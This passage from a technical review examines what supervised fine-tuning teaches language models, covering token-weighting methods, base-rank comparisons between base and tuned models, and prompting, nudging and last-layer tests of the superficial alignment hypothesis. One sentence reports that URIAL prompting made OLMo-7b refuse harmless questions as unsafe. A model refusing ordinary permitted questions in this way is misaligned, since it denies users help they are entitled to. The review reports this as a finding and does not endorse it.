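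*ssToken* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the current model with an earlier version of itself, often the base model, instead of a reference model, and favours tokens whose loss has fallen most since that version. The two versions are identical at the start of training, so this part of the selection is nearly random at first. Later it will favour template tokens if their loss has fallen furthest, which makes it unsuitable for measuring which tokens account for the fall.

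The other half of their score comes from attention, the mechanism by which a model uses earlier tokens to process a new one. Qin and colleagues add up the attention from each answer token to the prompt. This comes closer to the definition of a content token, which depends on the prompt. But it may overrate stock openings, because the attention weights at each position sum to 1 across the prompt and the answer so far, and at the start of an answer nearly all of that text is the prompt.

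In tests on general instruction data, the combined method beat training on all tokens by 0.8 to 2.2 points on average across four models. Qin and colleagues also included a random control, which Ye and colleagues did not. Training on a random 60% or 80% of the answer tokens gave average scores within about a point of training on all of them, and slightly higher for Qwen-2.5-14B (64.62 compared with 64.50). Models can evidently do without the direct training signal from many tokens, so the fact that a model scores as well after training without certain tokens doesn't show that they were surface tokens.

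### The model's own probability

In *ProFit*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) sort the tokens of an answer using only the probability that the model being trained gives to each one. To find out what this probability indicates, they had Gemini-3-Pro compare several answers to the same question and label tokens "core" if they carried the essential reasoning and "trivial" if other wording would have done as well. Under Qwen3-4B-Base, core tokens mostly had high probabilities, while trivial tokens were spread more widely and made up most of the low-probability group.

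ProFit therefore drops every token whose probability is below a threshold and trains on the rest, rechecking the probabilities as the model changes. In the Darwin answer, a threshold of 0.1 would drop "The", "answer" and the end-of-answer marker but keep "Charles" and "Darwin". This removes the surface tokens and keeps the content only because the base model knows the author. With the obscure novel from the earlier example, ProFit would also drop the author's name, and the model would get no direct training on the one fact in the answer. Liu and colleagues saw a hint of this problem on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Scores dropped slightly as the threshold rose, probably because rare names and terms fell below it, but the scores stayed above those for plain fine-tuning.

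A high-probability token can also be wrong. Shen, Qin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* that models can be confident about false statements, and a method that relies on confidence will then reinforce the error.

The results varied greatly between models. After training on 2,000 examples, Qwen3-4B-Base averaged 52.3% across five tests with ProFit and 41.4% with plain fine-tuning. About nine tenths of the difference came from school mathematics problems and a test of following formatting instructions. On the mathematics problems, plain fine-tuning cut the score from 82.5% to 55.4%, so ProFit's advantage came largely from avoiding this drop. For Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, ProFit's average gain over plain fine-tuning was about half a point or less.

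### Why SHAD and ProFit disagree

The two methods seem to treat high-loss tokens in opposite ways. Ye and colleagues put extra weight on whichever group of tokens has the higher loss, usually the reasoning. Liu and colleagues drop the tokens with the highest loss because those tokens are mostly incidental wording. Both groups report better scores than plain fine-tuning.

The conflict comes partly from a difference in scale. Ye and colleagues weight two large groups of tokens, and a group with a high average loss can contain many tokens that the model predicts well. A training run could combine the methods by giving SHAD's reasoning group more weight and dropping the least likely tokens in that group.

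The definitions also differ, and this probably explains most of the disagreement. SHAD looks for tokens that many answers in the dataset share. Liu and colleagues look for tokens that another correct answer to the same question could have worded differently. These are separate properties, and a token can have either one without the other:

| | A correct answer needs it | Other wording would do |
|---|---|---|
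| Many answers share it | the "Action" field name | "Based on the user's request" |
| Specific to this prompt | the city passed to a weather function | "top-rated smartphones" instead of "best-rated phones" |

The methods should agree on how to classify the city and the phrase "Based on the user's request". They can disagree on the field name, which SHAD classifies as boilerplate even though a correct answer requires it, and on the description of the phones, which is specific to the prompt but replaceable.

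The data affects which of these cases are common. The tool-use answers repeat the same layout thousands of times, so the model soon assigns it high probability, and the low-loss tokens are largely boilerplate. In varied answers to mathematics problems, a calculation may be easy to predict once it has begun, while the wording remains uncertain. Liu and colleagues limit their main assumption to tasks that depend heavily on logic.

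The type of task is probably not the whole explanation, because developers have used probability weighting for tool use too. The *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool-use model whose developers multiplied each token's loss by its probability p and added a penalty to keep the model close to its starting point. Multiplying by p changes the push on the correct token's score from 1 − p to p(1 − p). In the Darwin answer, "answer" has a probability of 0.02 and "Darwin" 0.98, so both get a push of about 0.02 instead of differing fiftyfold, as they do under the ordinary loss. The developers' choice shows that probability weighting can work on tool-use data, but not that it would beat SHAD.

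The effect of the selection rule also depends on the model being trained. ProFit favours tokens the model predicts confidently, and Liu and colleagues compared it with a nearly opposite rule, which trains only on tokens where the model is uncertain what comes next. On Qwen3-4B-Base this rule scored 39.6%, far below ProFit's 52.3%, but on Llama-3.1-8B both scored 27.0%.

Neither group ran the other's method on its own data, so it is still unclear how much the definition, the data and the model each matter. A direct test would label the same answers with both methods, count the tokens in each of the four cells above and train several models with each cell removed in turn.

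Shen and colleagues argue that all of these methods are versions of one idea. They give each token a priority Φ and minimize

−[Φ₁ ln p₁ + Φ₂ ln p₂ + … + Φₙ ln pₙ]

Plain fine-tuning sets every Φ to 1, ProFit uses 0 or 1, and reasoning-highlighted fine-tuning uses values in between. Shen and colleagues argue that with equal weights, frequent, easy tokens dominate the training signal before the model learns rare but important ones. Their claim is about the average gradient per token, which is hard to reconcile with the push of 1 − p, since an easy token has a p close to 1 and so gets little push. Easy tokens could still dominate the total gradient because there are so many of them, or early in training, before the model has learned them.

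Shen and colleagues make a good case for weighting tokens differently, but their formula doesn't determine which tokens should get the higher weights. They list ProFit among the methods that amplify rare, informative tokens, although ProFit drops the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability.

### Hard cases

Some phrases belong to a template and also express a decision. Ye and colleagues give the examples "Based on" and "should call", which could be stock wording or part of the reasoning. Suppose half the prompts in a dataset require a function call. The base model gives "call" a probability of 0.1 at the point where the answer says what to do. Shuffled training teaches it that half of all answers continue this way, so the probability rises to 0.5 and the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.69 nats. SHAD labels the token boilerplate, even though the prompt determines whether to call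 a function.

A third model, trained on the correctly matched answers, might reach a probability of 0.98 and a loss of 0.02. Of the total fall of 2.28 nats, 1.61 would come from learning how common the phrase is and 0.67 from learning when to use it. Dividing the fall this way is more accurate than assigning the token to one class, though it requires two training runs. Researchers can also use the shuffled run as a control when they judge what a model already knew by how fast it fits the data.

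Content copied from earlier in the answer also needs separate treatment. The function name in the Action field is a content token by definition because it depends on the prompt, but the model has already chosen the function in the Thought field. If the loss on the second mention falls, the model may only have learned that the Action field repeats a name from the Thought field. Counting the second mention as content would make the model look better at choosing functions, while counting it as template would hide that the name differs between prompts. The same applies to the later parts of a name, such as "Darwin" after "Charles". The safest course is to report the loss on first mentions and copies separately.

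Ye and colleagues acknowledge that SHAD can also fail when boilerplate varies widely. Suppose some answers in a dataset open with "Certainly", but the shuffled 1% happens to contain only "Sure" and "Of course". Training on that sample might lower the probability of "Certainly" from 0.05 to 0.01. The token's loss would rise by 1.61 nats, and SHAD would label it as reasoning. A larger sample would help, but not with openings that are rare in the whole dataset.

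ProFit would drop "Certainly" at either probability, but it would drop the name of the obscure novelist for the same reason. Comparing several correct answers to the same question would separate the two, because the name appears in all of them and "Certainly" only in some. Liu and colleagues had Gemini-3-Pro label tokens with such answers to compare. They point out, however, that each extra answer per question adds to the cost of collection, and that difficult subjects often need expert writers.

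## Comparing the base and fine-tuned models token by token

Besides sorting the training answers, researchers can find out what fine-tuning teaches by taking an answer the fine-tuned model has written and checking at each token whether the base model would have picked the same one. Lin and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023 as their more direct test of the superficial alignment hypothesis. They found that the two models mostly agree and differ mainly on stylistic words. Later studies found the same pattern in some other models, but also found that it changes with some kinds of training.

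### Base rank

The difference between the next-token probabilities of the two models in the same context is the token distribution shift. A model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, so Lin and colleagues reduced the comparison to one number per position:

1. The fine-tuned model answers a prompt by greedy decoding, which means that it always picks its most probable token.
2. At each position in this answer, the researchers give the base model the prompt and everything the fine-tuned model has written so far.
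3. They sort the base model's candidates for the next token by probability and look up the token that the fine-tuned model picked. Its place in the list is the base rank.

A position is unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is greater than 3. A base model sampling from its probabilities could easily produce a marginal token but would rarely produce a shifted one.

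In one of their examples, someone asks who created Superman. Llama-2-7b-chat thanks the user for asking and names Jerry Siegel and Joe Shuster, "two American comic book artists and writers". These are the leading candidates for the token after "book":

| Token | Base model | Fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| writers | 58.2% | 45.4% |
| cre (the start of "creators") | 16.4% | 3.3% |
| artists | 13.2% | 48.4% |

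The fine-tuned model picked "artists", which is third in the base model's list, so the position is marginal. But it gave "artists" a probability only three percentage points higher than "writers", and both words describe the pair correctly, so the change in rank doesn't indicate a change in knowledge.

### The results on Llama-2 and Mistral

Lin and colleagues ran the comparison on 1,000 prompts. Between Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. They also compared Llama-2 with Vicuna-7b, and Mistral-7b with its Instruct version. They give the shifted share across the three pairs as 5–7% in one passage and 5–8% in another. Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-2-chat also had reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the low share doesn't depend on reinforcement learning.

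The tokens at shifted positions were mostly stylistic. Some open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello", "glad"), some start a list ("Here", "including", "1"), and "Rem" begins the closing reminder "Remember". Others belong to refusals and warnings, such as "However", "cannot" and "sorry". The choice of prompts probably made refusal words more common, because 200 of the 1,000 prompts were designed to test for harmful answers. Words that carried the information were usually at unshifted positions. In an answer about the Chihuahua, these included the breed's name, weight and length.

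*Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis on larger and newer models, Llama-2-70b and Gemma-2-27b, and on OLMo-7b. It found that the less certain the base model was about the next token, the more often the fine-tuned model picked a different one. The base model gave its most likely token a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions that *Nudging* attributes to alignment.

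This makes the stylistic pattern less surprising. An answer can open in many ways, and where several tokens are nearly tied, a small change in probability can change their order. But almost nothing except "uster" can follow "Joe Sh", so a fine-tuned model would have to change a great deal to rank another token first there.

### Early and late positions

The two models differ most at the start of an answer. Lin and colleagues tracked this with the base rank, the probability that the base model gave to the fine-tuned model's token, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The divergence fell over the course of the answer, and the probability rose until it was close to 1 near the end. The average base rank was below 5 soon after the fifth token.

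A longer prefix gives the base model more context, which probably explains most of this decline. But answers differ in length, so an average at token 400 covers only answers with at least 400 tokens, which may differ in kind from shorter ones. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025), which applies base rank to reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, warns that absolute positions can mislead for this reason. It divides each answer into 100 equal parts and compares relative positions instead.

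The decline also isn't universal. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, with the predictions of three 1.5-billion-parameter models. It counted a disagreement wherever the large and small models' top-ranked tokens differed, a stricter test of agreement than Lin and colleagues' threshold of rank 3. When the small model was a base model or an ordinary instruction-tuned model, the disagreement rate first fell to about 0.2, then rose back to about 0.3 and stayed there.

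The large reasoning model was more than twenty times as large as the three small models, so size could explain part of the disagreement. One of the small models, a reasoning model from the same family trained on similar data, agreed closely with the large one from the start. Since the size gap was the same in all three comparisons, most of the extra disagreement with the other two probably comes from the reasoning training.

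Li and colleagues then measured disagreement by position within each sentence. It fell from about 0.4 to 0.15 over the first few tokens and kept falling until the next sentence began. The models disagreed mostly on the words "wait", "perhaps", "maybe", "let" and "alternatively". Each new sentence is another point where the reasoning model's text can question a result or turn to another approach, which would explain why the disagreement rate stays high throughout the answer.

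Li and colleagues describe the disagreement as largely superficial, but they also conclude that reasoning ability is less superficial than instruction-following. Both can be true, because a stylistic word such as "wait" can also mark a real decision about what to do next.

### When content words shift

Lin and colleagues compared finished models, so they could not vary the training. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned each of their base models in two ways, with full fine-tuning and with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). Full fine-tuning updates all of a model's parameters, while LoRA freezes them and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

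With LoRA, the fine-tuned model stayed close to the base model, however many examples it trained on. The shifted tokens were mainly stylistic words such as "typically" and "However", and the divergence was highest in the first 5% of each sentence. Full fine-tuning moved the model much further. It shifted tokens of every kind, and the divergence was more even across the sentence. Larger models shifted less under both methods.

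The pattern that Lin and colleagues described therefore fits LoRA better than full fine-tuning in these experiments. But Ghosh and colleagues used the same learning rate and three passes through the data for both methods, so the LoRA models may have learned less. Comparing the two methods at equal training loss would show whether LoRA itself limits the changes to style.

The mistakes of the fully fine-tuned models are the most telling evidence about content. Four experts marked phrases in the answers that were false or unhelpful to the person asking. About 89% of the tokens in these phrases were shifted or marginal, compared with 22.3% of all tokens in Lin and colleagues' analysis of Llama-2-chat. About 72% of the marked phrases appeared word for word in the fine-tuning data. One model, asked about the longest and shortest words in English, borrowed from training examples about the longest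 basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

A phrase could match by coincidence in a dataset of thousands of answers, so the experts also read the training examples that contained it. They judged that 87% of 1,000 false phrases came from a training example about a related concept. For LoRA models, the figure was 13.9% of 500 phrases.

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning at this scale does not improve a model's knowledge, though they accept that fine-tuning on a particular domain or task might. They found that LoRA models trained on 1,000 general examples were more factual than fully fine-tuned ones trained on up to 326,000. But a model that reproduces a phrase from its training data has stored some of that data's content. The experiments therefore contradict the claim that fine-tuning teaches only style, but they support the weaker claim that the stored content made answers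 worse.

*ADEPT* (2025) describes training of that kind. Its method copies some of a base model's layers, inserts the copies and trains only the copies on medical or mathematical text. For comparison, the researchers trained all the parameters of the original model on the same text. The training was continued pretraining on around 15 billion tokens per subject, with some instruction examples mixed in, rather than ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The researchers measured base rank on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

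After medical training with the added layers, the most strongly shifted tokens included "diagnosis", "symptoms", "arthritis" and "MRI". After mathematical training they included "theorem" and "equation". After medical training of all the parameters, the top tokens had no clear subject and included "Registered", "median" and an end-of-turn marker. Domain words can therefore dominate the shifted positions after domain training, but they do not always do so.

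These lists rank tokens by how far they rose, measured as the base rank divided by the new rank, so a rare word that made one large jump can top the list. A medical word at a shifted position also doesn't necessarily mean the model learned a new medical fact. Zhang and Wu found with biomedical abstracts that much of the gain from training on a subject comes from learning to expect its topic and style.

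Reinforcement learning leaves far more positions unchanged. In *The Imitation Game*, Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained models on reasoning problems in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the models imitated worked solutions. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), they wrote their own solutions and received rewards for correct results. The study's "base" models are Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. At least some of these had already been fine-tuned, so the percentages describe the effect of a further round.

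The table lists these measurements with the original one for Llama-2. The studies used different models and texts, so small differences between their results mean little.

| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b to its chat version | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Reasoning problems, supervised fine-tuning | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| Reasoning problems, GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
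| Medical text, all parameters | 75.6% | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| Medical text, added layers only | 88.8% | 9.0% | 2.2% |
| Mathematical text, all parameters | 85.5% | 10.2% | 4.4% |
| Mathematical text, added layers only | 91.5% | 7.3% | 1.2% |

The medical run on all parameters is evidence against reading the Llama-2 figures as proof that tuning is superficial. It was meant to teach medicine from billions of tokens of text, yet it left about as many positions unshifted as chat tuning did. The mathematical run left more. If leaving 78% of positions unshifted were enough to show that a model had learned only style, these runs would count as style training too.

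The GRPO results also suggest that the number of shifted positions is a poor guide to how much a model's performance has changed. GRPO shifted only one position in 500, but it raised Qwen3-8B's score on Zhang and colleagues' own reasoning test from 41.2% to 52.2%. Supervised fine-tuning shifted over twenty times as many positions and raised the score to only 44.5%. The other two models also gained more from GRPO than from supervised fine-tuning on this test.

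Part of the reason may be that GRPO trains a model on its own solutions, so it seldom pushes the model towards tokens it would hardly ever produce. Supervised fine-tuning has to fit someone else's phrasing. The tokens that shifted under supervised fine-tuning included "requested", "allowed" and "algorithm", while those under GRPO included "count", "sum" and "determined". Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that GRPO changes the reasoning more directly. The word lists are weak evidence for that, since "count" and "sum" are also common in the wording of such problems. The difference in scores is more convincing.

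### Help from the prefix

At every position, the base model predicts the next token of an answer that the fine-tuned model has already begun. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether the base model would start answering on its own, which base models often fail to do. In the moon-landing example, the early GPT model followed one request with another. If its prefix had included the first sentence of a good explanation, it might well have continued the explanation.

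Lin and colleagues see this as part of their argument. They reason that the base model must already have the knowledge, because it can complete the answer once it has an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". The inference is good for facts that first appear at unshifted positions, but it doesn't show that the base model would have reached those positions on its own.

For Llama-2, the base model's most likely token differs from the fine-tuned model's at 22.3% of positions. If these positions were spread evenly, a base model decoding greedily on its own would diverge from the fine-tuned model's answer after four or five tokens on average. Disagreements cluster at the start, so the real figure is probably lower. After the first disagreement, the comparison shows how the base model continues a text it would not have written.

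A single token can also reverse an answer. In another of Lin and colleagues' examples, someone asks whether Facebook's parent company changed its name. Mistral-7b-Instruct answers that it did not and is still called Facebook, Inc. The base model, prompted with a few example answers, correctly answers that it became Meta Platforms. The decisive token is "No" instead of "Yes". After "No", the base model would probably also favour a statement that the name had stayed the same, so most of the wrong answer could be unshifted even though the fine-tuned model had lost the fact or at least stopped using it.

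The same could happen when a model gains a fact. If fine-tuning teaches it the name of an obscure novelist, the first part of the name may be shifted, while the base model can easily predict the rest of the answer. The later parts of names and numbers, like "Darwin" after "Charles", also raise the share of unshifted tokens without adding separate evidence of knowledge. In the Superman answer, "Siegel" takes two tokens, "Shuster" takes two, and the year 1938 takes at least four.

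The prompt layout also helps the base model. Lin and colleagues gave the chat model its official template, with a long instruction to be helpful and safe. They gave the base model a plainer layout, with the question under the label "Query" and the unfinished answer under the label "Answer", which makes the base model more likely to continue with the right kind of text. Using a plainer layout is sensible because a base model has never learned the chat markers, but some of the disagreement may come from the different layouts instead of the training. Running the fine-tuned model with both layouts would show how much the layout matters.

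To see what a base model does without the prefix, researchers have to let it write its own text. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, did this for 17 models, some of them instruction-tuned, and counted 24 stylistic features such as headers, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". Each count was then compared with how often the feature occurs in human writing:

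amplification ratio = frequency in the model's text ÷ frequency in human text

A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the feature as often as people do. The study includes four pairs of base and instruction-tuned models:

| Model | Mean ratio, base | Mean ratio, tuned | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
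| Mistral-7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

None of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that alignment training neither creates nor worsens the stylistic distortion. This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues, who found that alignment training mainly changed style.

But a non-significant result doesn't rule out an effect. The mean ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs. The test was unlikely to detect this because a few features have such large ratios that the averages are very noisy. For example, OLMo-1B-Instruct used headers about 2,100 times as often as the human text. If the mean weights all 24 features equally, headers alone account for about 87 of the model's mean ratio of 104.6.

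Before any instruction tuning, the base model Llama-3.1-8B used "delve into" about 178 times as often as the human text. Mahapatra suggests that requests for explanations bring out a formal kind of writing in which such features are common anyway. Some of the style that people associate with chatbots may therefore come from the base model's response to the prompt. This is consistent with the rank comparison, since a base model that already tends towards formal explanation would make many of the same word choices as a chatbot.

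### Shifted positions and the fall in loss

The loss on a token can fall without the token changing rank, so the share of positions that shifted doesn't measure how much of the total fall came from them. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, with counts close to those for Llama-2 and made-up probabilities.

| Position | Tokens | Probability before | Probability after | Fall per token (nats) | Share of the fall |
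|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unshifted | 78 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 0.29 | 33% |
| Marginal | 15 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1.39 | 30% |
| Shifted | 7 | 0.02 | 0.80 | 3.69 | 37% |

The shifted tokens make up 7% of the answer but account for 37% of the fall in loss. The unshifted tokens, where the comparison finds no change, account for a third. If the base model had already given the unshifted tokens a probability of 0.94, the shifted tokens would account for 55% of the fall, even though the number of shifted and unshifted tokens would be the same.

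Shifted tokens are also not the same group as surface tokens. The surface phrase "The answer is" could be unshifted if the base model already favours this wording, even if the loss on those tokens still has far to fall. The first part of a newly learned name could be shifted, although it is content.

Another obstacle is that training loss comes from the example answers in the dataset, while base rank comes from answers that the fine-tuned model wrote. Greedy decoding picks the fine-tuned model's most probable token at each step, so the model's loss on these answers is unusually low. In the Superman answer, fine-tuning lowers the loss on "artists" from 2.03 to 0.73 nats. If the reference answer had said "writers" at that point, the same change in the model would have raised the loss from 0.54 to 0.79 nats.

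The token-by-token loss calculation avoids this problem because both models score existing answers. If researchers also saved each token's rank under both models, they could see how many surface and content tokens changed rank and how much of the fall in loss each group accounted for.

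## Testing whether a change of style reproduces the gains of fine-tuning

The base-rank comparison gives the base model the start of a good answer at every position. A harder test lets the base model write the whole answer, with help that affects only its style. If fine-tuning changes only style, this help should produce the same gains. Researchers have tried prompts, a second model that supplies occasional words, hand-written rules and a retrained output layer.

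Performance gap recovered, the measure that Burns and colleagues used for weak supervision, also works here if the gap is taken as the difference between the base model's score and the fine-tuned model's.

If the intervention couldn't supply new knowledge, a value near 1 means that these gains didn't require any. The fine-tuned model may still have learned facts that the test didn't cover. A low value is harder to interpret, because fine-tuning may have taught the model something, or the intervention may have been too weak to bring out what the base model already had.

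Counting the tokens that change rank can't replace this test. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (Hewitt, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains why with an analogy from chess. A weak chess program might choose the same move as a strong one 95% of the time, but working out which moves to change, and how, could still be very difficult.

### Three examples in a prompt

Lin and colleagues followed their rank comparison with URIAL, a fixed prompt of 1,011 tokens that they put before every question to a base model. It starts with a general description of a helpful, polite and honest assistant, adapted from Llama-2-chat's instructions, followed by three sample questions with answers. The answers restate the question in a friendly way, give details, as numbered points where that suits the question, and end with a short summary. One sample question is about the best way to torture a friend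 who stole money. In the sample answer, the assistant comforts the person, explains the ethical problem and suggests something better.

GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the answers to the 1,000 prompts from the rank comparison. They gave marks from 1 to 5 for six qualities, including factuality and safety. These are the averages:

| Model | Base model, simple template | Base model with URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
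|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral-7b | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama-2-70b | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For Llama-2-7b, the prompt closed 91% of the gap, and the larger model did better with the prompt than with fine-tuning. A prompt with sample answers in a plain style raised Llama-2-7b's average to only 3.18. That prompt also lacked the description of the assistant, so the change of style may not explain the whole difference between the two prompts.

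The prompt also raised Llama-2-7b's factuality score from 3.14 to 4.16, closing 91% of the gap with the chat version, which scored 4.26. If the scores are right, most of the facts must have come from pretraining, as with LIMA. But a grader might also overrate the accuracy of an orderly answer. GPT-4's preferences matched those of human judges in 87.8% of comparisons, though people may have the same bias.

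On tests with fixed criteria, however, prompting reproduced only a small part of the gains from fine-tuning. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, gave the same prompt to Llama-2-7b and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy rose from 3.7% to 4.9%, while the chat version scored 23.0%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 34% to 41%, compared with 68% for the chat version. Lin and colleagues also found that base models with URIAL were weak at coding and mathematics, and they accept that such tasks may still need fine-tuning.

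A prompt can also fail for reasons unrelated to knowledge. *Nudging* prompted models with URIAL's examples on 11 benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge. The examples raised Gemma-2-27b's average from 12.4% to 59.8% but lowered OLMo-7b's from 28.9% to 16.2%. They made OLMo refuse harmless questions as unsafe, and it got every question about coin flips wrong.

### Words from a smaller model

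The main experiment in *Nudging* changes the base model's answer as it is being written. A large base model works with a small model that has already had alignment training:

1. The base model writes until its most likely next token has a probability below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4.
2. The small model supplies the next word.
3. The base model continues from there until it is uncertain again.

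In most tests the small model supplied only about 10% of the tokens, largely list markers and words such as "Great", "Here" and "In". These are the average scores on the 11 benchmarks, in percent:

| Models (large, small) | Large base | Small aligned | Large aligned | Large base with nudging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 (70b, 7b) | 33.8 | 42.5 | 56.7 | 57.9 |
| Gemma-2 (27b, 2b) | 12.4 | 55.7 | 74.4 | 70.3 |
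| OLMo (7b, 1b) | 28.9 | 31.3 | 39.2 | 40.8 |

Nudging recovered 93% of the gap for Gemma-2 and slightly more than the whole gap for the other two. But the small Gemma model would have closed 70% of the gap on its own, so it could have contributed more than style. A base model may be as uncertain about a digit as about an opening phrase, and the small model then supplies the digit. The small model also determines when the answer ends. Each time it is used, it drafts a short continuation, and the program keeps the whole draft if it finishes the answer.

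This explanation is unlikely, at least for a test that asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. The base model, Gemma-2-27b, got 6.7% of these right and the small aligned model 4.7%, but together they got 86.0%, more than the large aligned model's 82.0%. The small model fails 95% of the time alone, so it can't have supplied most of the answers. The base model must have been able to do the task once it had suitable wording to follow. Results with other model sizes also support this, since replacing the small model with a larger one made little difference, whereas a larger base model raised scores substantially.

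Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from stopping after the answer. Asked how many slices of apple three people ate, Llama-2-70b gives a wrong sum and then writes out the question again. *Nudging* and Chen and colleagues both take the last number in the output as the model's answer. A base model that solves a problem and then starts another is therefore likely to get no credit, and its score understates its ability at arithmetic. Fine-tuning or nudging can raise that score just by making the model stop after its answer.

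### Training without prompts, and three rules

Hewitt and colleagues asked whether a model needs to see any prompts in training to learn to answer them. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b on the 1,030 answers in their copy of the LIMA data, each after an empty prompt. The loss for an answer was therefore

−ln P(answer | empty prompt)

Another copy of the model was trained on the same answers with their prompts, and an automatic judge compared the two copies' answers to new questions. The copy trained without prompts won 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean the two were equally good. The base model, without fine-tuning, won only 2.4% of the time against the copy trained with prompts. For OLMo-7b, the figures were 43.7% and 4.7%.

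Training on answers alone can't have taught the model which answer belongs to which prompt, so it must have learned this in pretraining. To check, Hewitt and colleagues compared the probability a model gives the right answer to a prompt with the probability it gives an answer to a different prompt. Llama-2-7b gave the right answer the higher probability 80.4% of the time before any tuning, and 77.4% after ordinary instruction tuning. A base model can therefore rank a suitable answer above an unsuitable one but still give it too low a probability to generate it. The 80.4% figure may understate this ability, because an answer's probability falls as it gets longer, so a short wrong answer can have a higher probability than a long right one.

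Some answers restate the question, which could have put the prompts back into the training data. Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 find and rewrite the 99 answers that did this. OLMo's win rate was still 43.3%.

This training resembles the shuffled-answer control, except that the prompts are missing instead of mismatched. A model trained on mismatched prompts learns to ignore the question, but a model trained on empty prompts doesn't. This is why the probability of "Charles" fell in the earlier example, where the prompts were mismatched. Neither method limits training to style, since the answers still contain names and facts. Hewitt and colleagues' result shows that pretraining supplied most of the link between questions and answers, but not whether the model also learned facts from the answers.

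The training answers don't even need to be in the right style. Hewitt and colleagues also trained Llama-2-7b on 571 poems with their titles, and it then won 22.9% of comparisons. When asked how the US states got their names, it answered in ordinary prose. The model trained on 1,000 school mathematics problems won 23.7%, but it kept the template of its training data, ending most answers to unrelated questions with four hash signs and a number. The model trained on chess games won only 2.1% and answered almost everything with a chess game.

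Finally, Hewitt and colleagues replaced training with rules that they wrote by hand. Each rule adds to or subtracts from a score r for certain tokens, and the new probability of a token is

p_new = p_base × eʳ / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are three rules:

1. The score of the end-of-answer marker is 15 × (answer length) / 250. After 100 tokens it is 6, which multiplies the marker's weight by about 400.
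2. Fifteen tokens have fixed scores. "I", which base models often use to refuse, gets −5, which divides its weight by about 150. List markers, headings, line breaks and exclamation marks get +1.
3. Every token that the answer already contains gets −1.5.

With these rules, Llama-2-7b won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned version. It won 10.4% without the rule for ending, 14.3% without the repetition penalty, and 16.3% without the fixed scores.

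The rules come closest to changing style alone. They don't depend on the prompt and can't supply facts, so everything informative in the answers came from the base model. But a win rate of 24.4% still leaves a large gap. Answers in the right form can also fail to answer the question. When asked about the names of the states, the model with rules described the size and settlement of the United States. Hewitt and colleagues concede that only one of the three answers they reprint is really good.

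### Retraining the last layer

Chen and colleagues tried to separate style from deeper changes by limiting which part of the model could change. At each position a language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden state h. Its final layer multiplies h by a matrix W to give every possible next token a score. Chen and colleagues left everything before the final layer as it was in the base model and trained only an adjustment to W:

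scores = (W + ΔW) × h

They chose the adjustment ΔW to bring the base model's next-token probabilities as close as possible to the chat model's. They call what this recovers superficial knowledge because the adjustment can change which token the model chooses but not how it relates the tokens it has read.

In both the 7B and 13B Llama-2 models, the new layer eliminated toxic and harmful answers, just as full alignment training had. The 7B model's mathematics accuracy rose from 0.037 to 0.140, compared with 0.230 for the chat model, and its truthfulness score rose from 0.34 to 0.66, compared with 0.68. Across both models, the layer recovered 58% of the gain in mathematics and 78% of the gain in truthfulness. The truthfulness test had only 100 questions, so the 78% figure is rough.

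On a problem about a bakery, the new layer improves the model's working, but the total is still wrong. Someone buys three dozen doughnuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 a dozen and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55 a dozen. The base model adds the three prices without multiplying them by the quantities and gets $203. With the new layer, the model opens with "To find the total cost" and correctly works out $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894 instead of $694. The chat model gets the right total.

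The base model gets one digit wrong, and the total depends on it. Even when Chen and colleagues gave the base model the chat model's answer up to that point, its most likely token was still "8", where the chat model wrote "6". Most of the other differences between the two models in that answer are in wording, such as "To" in place of a heading mark.

The layout also changed the calculation, though layout of this kind counts as style by most definitions. Once the model wrote a line for each item, it multiplied by the quantities, which it had failed to do before. Each line then became context for the next. In another problem, about a runner who does three sprints three times a week, the new layer produced an equally neat answer but left out one of the factors of three.

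The fraction recovered on GSM8K varies widely with the intervention and the model:

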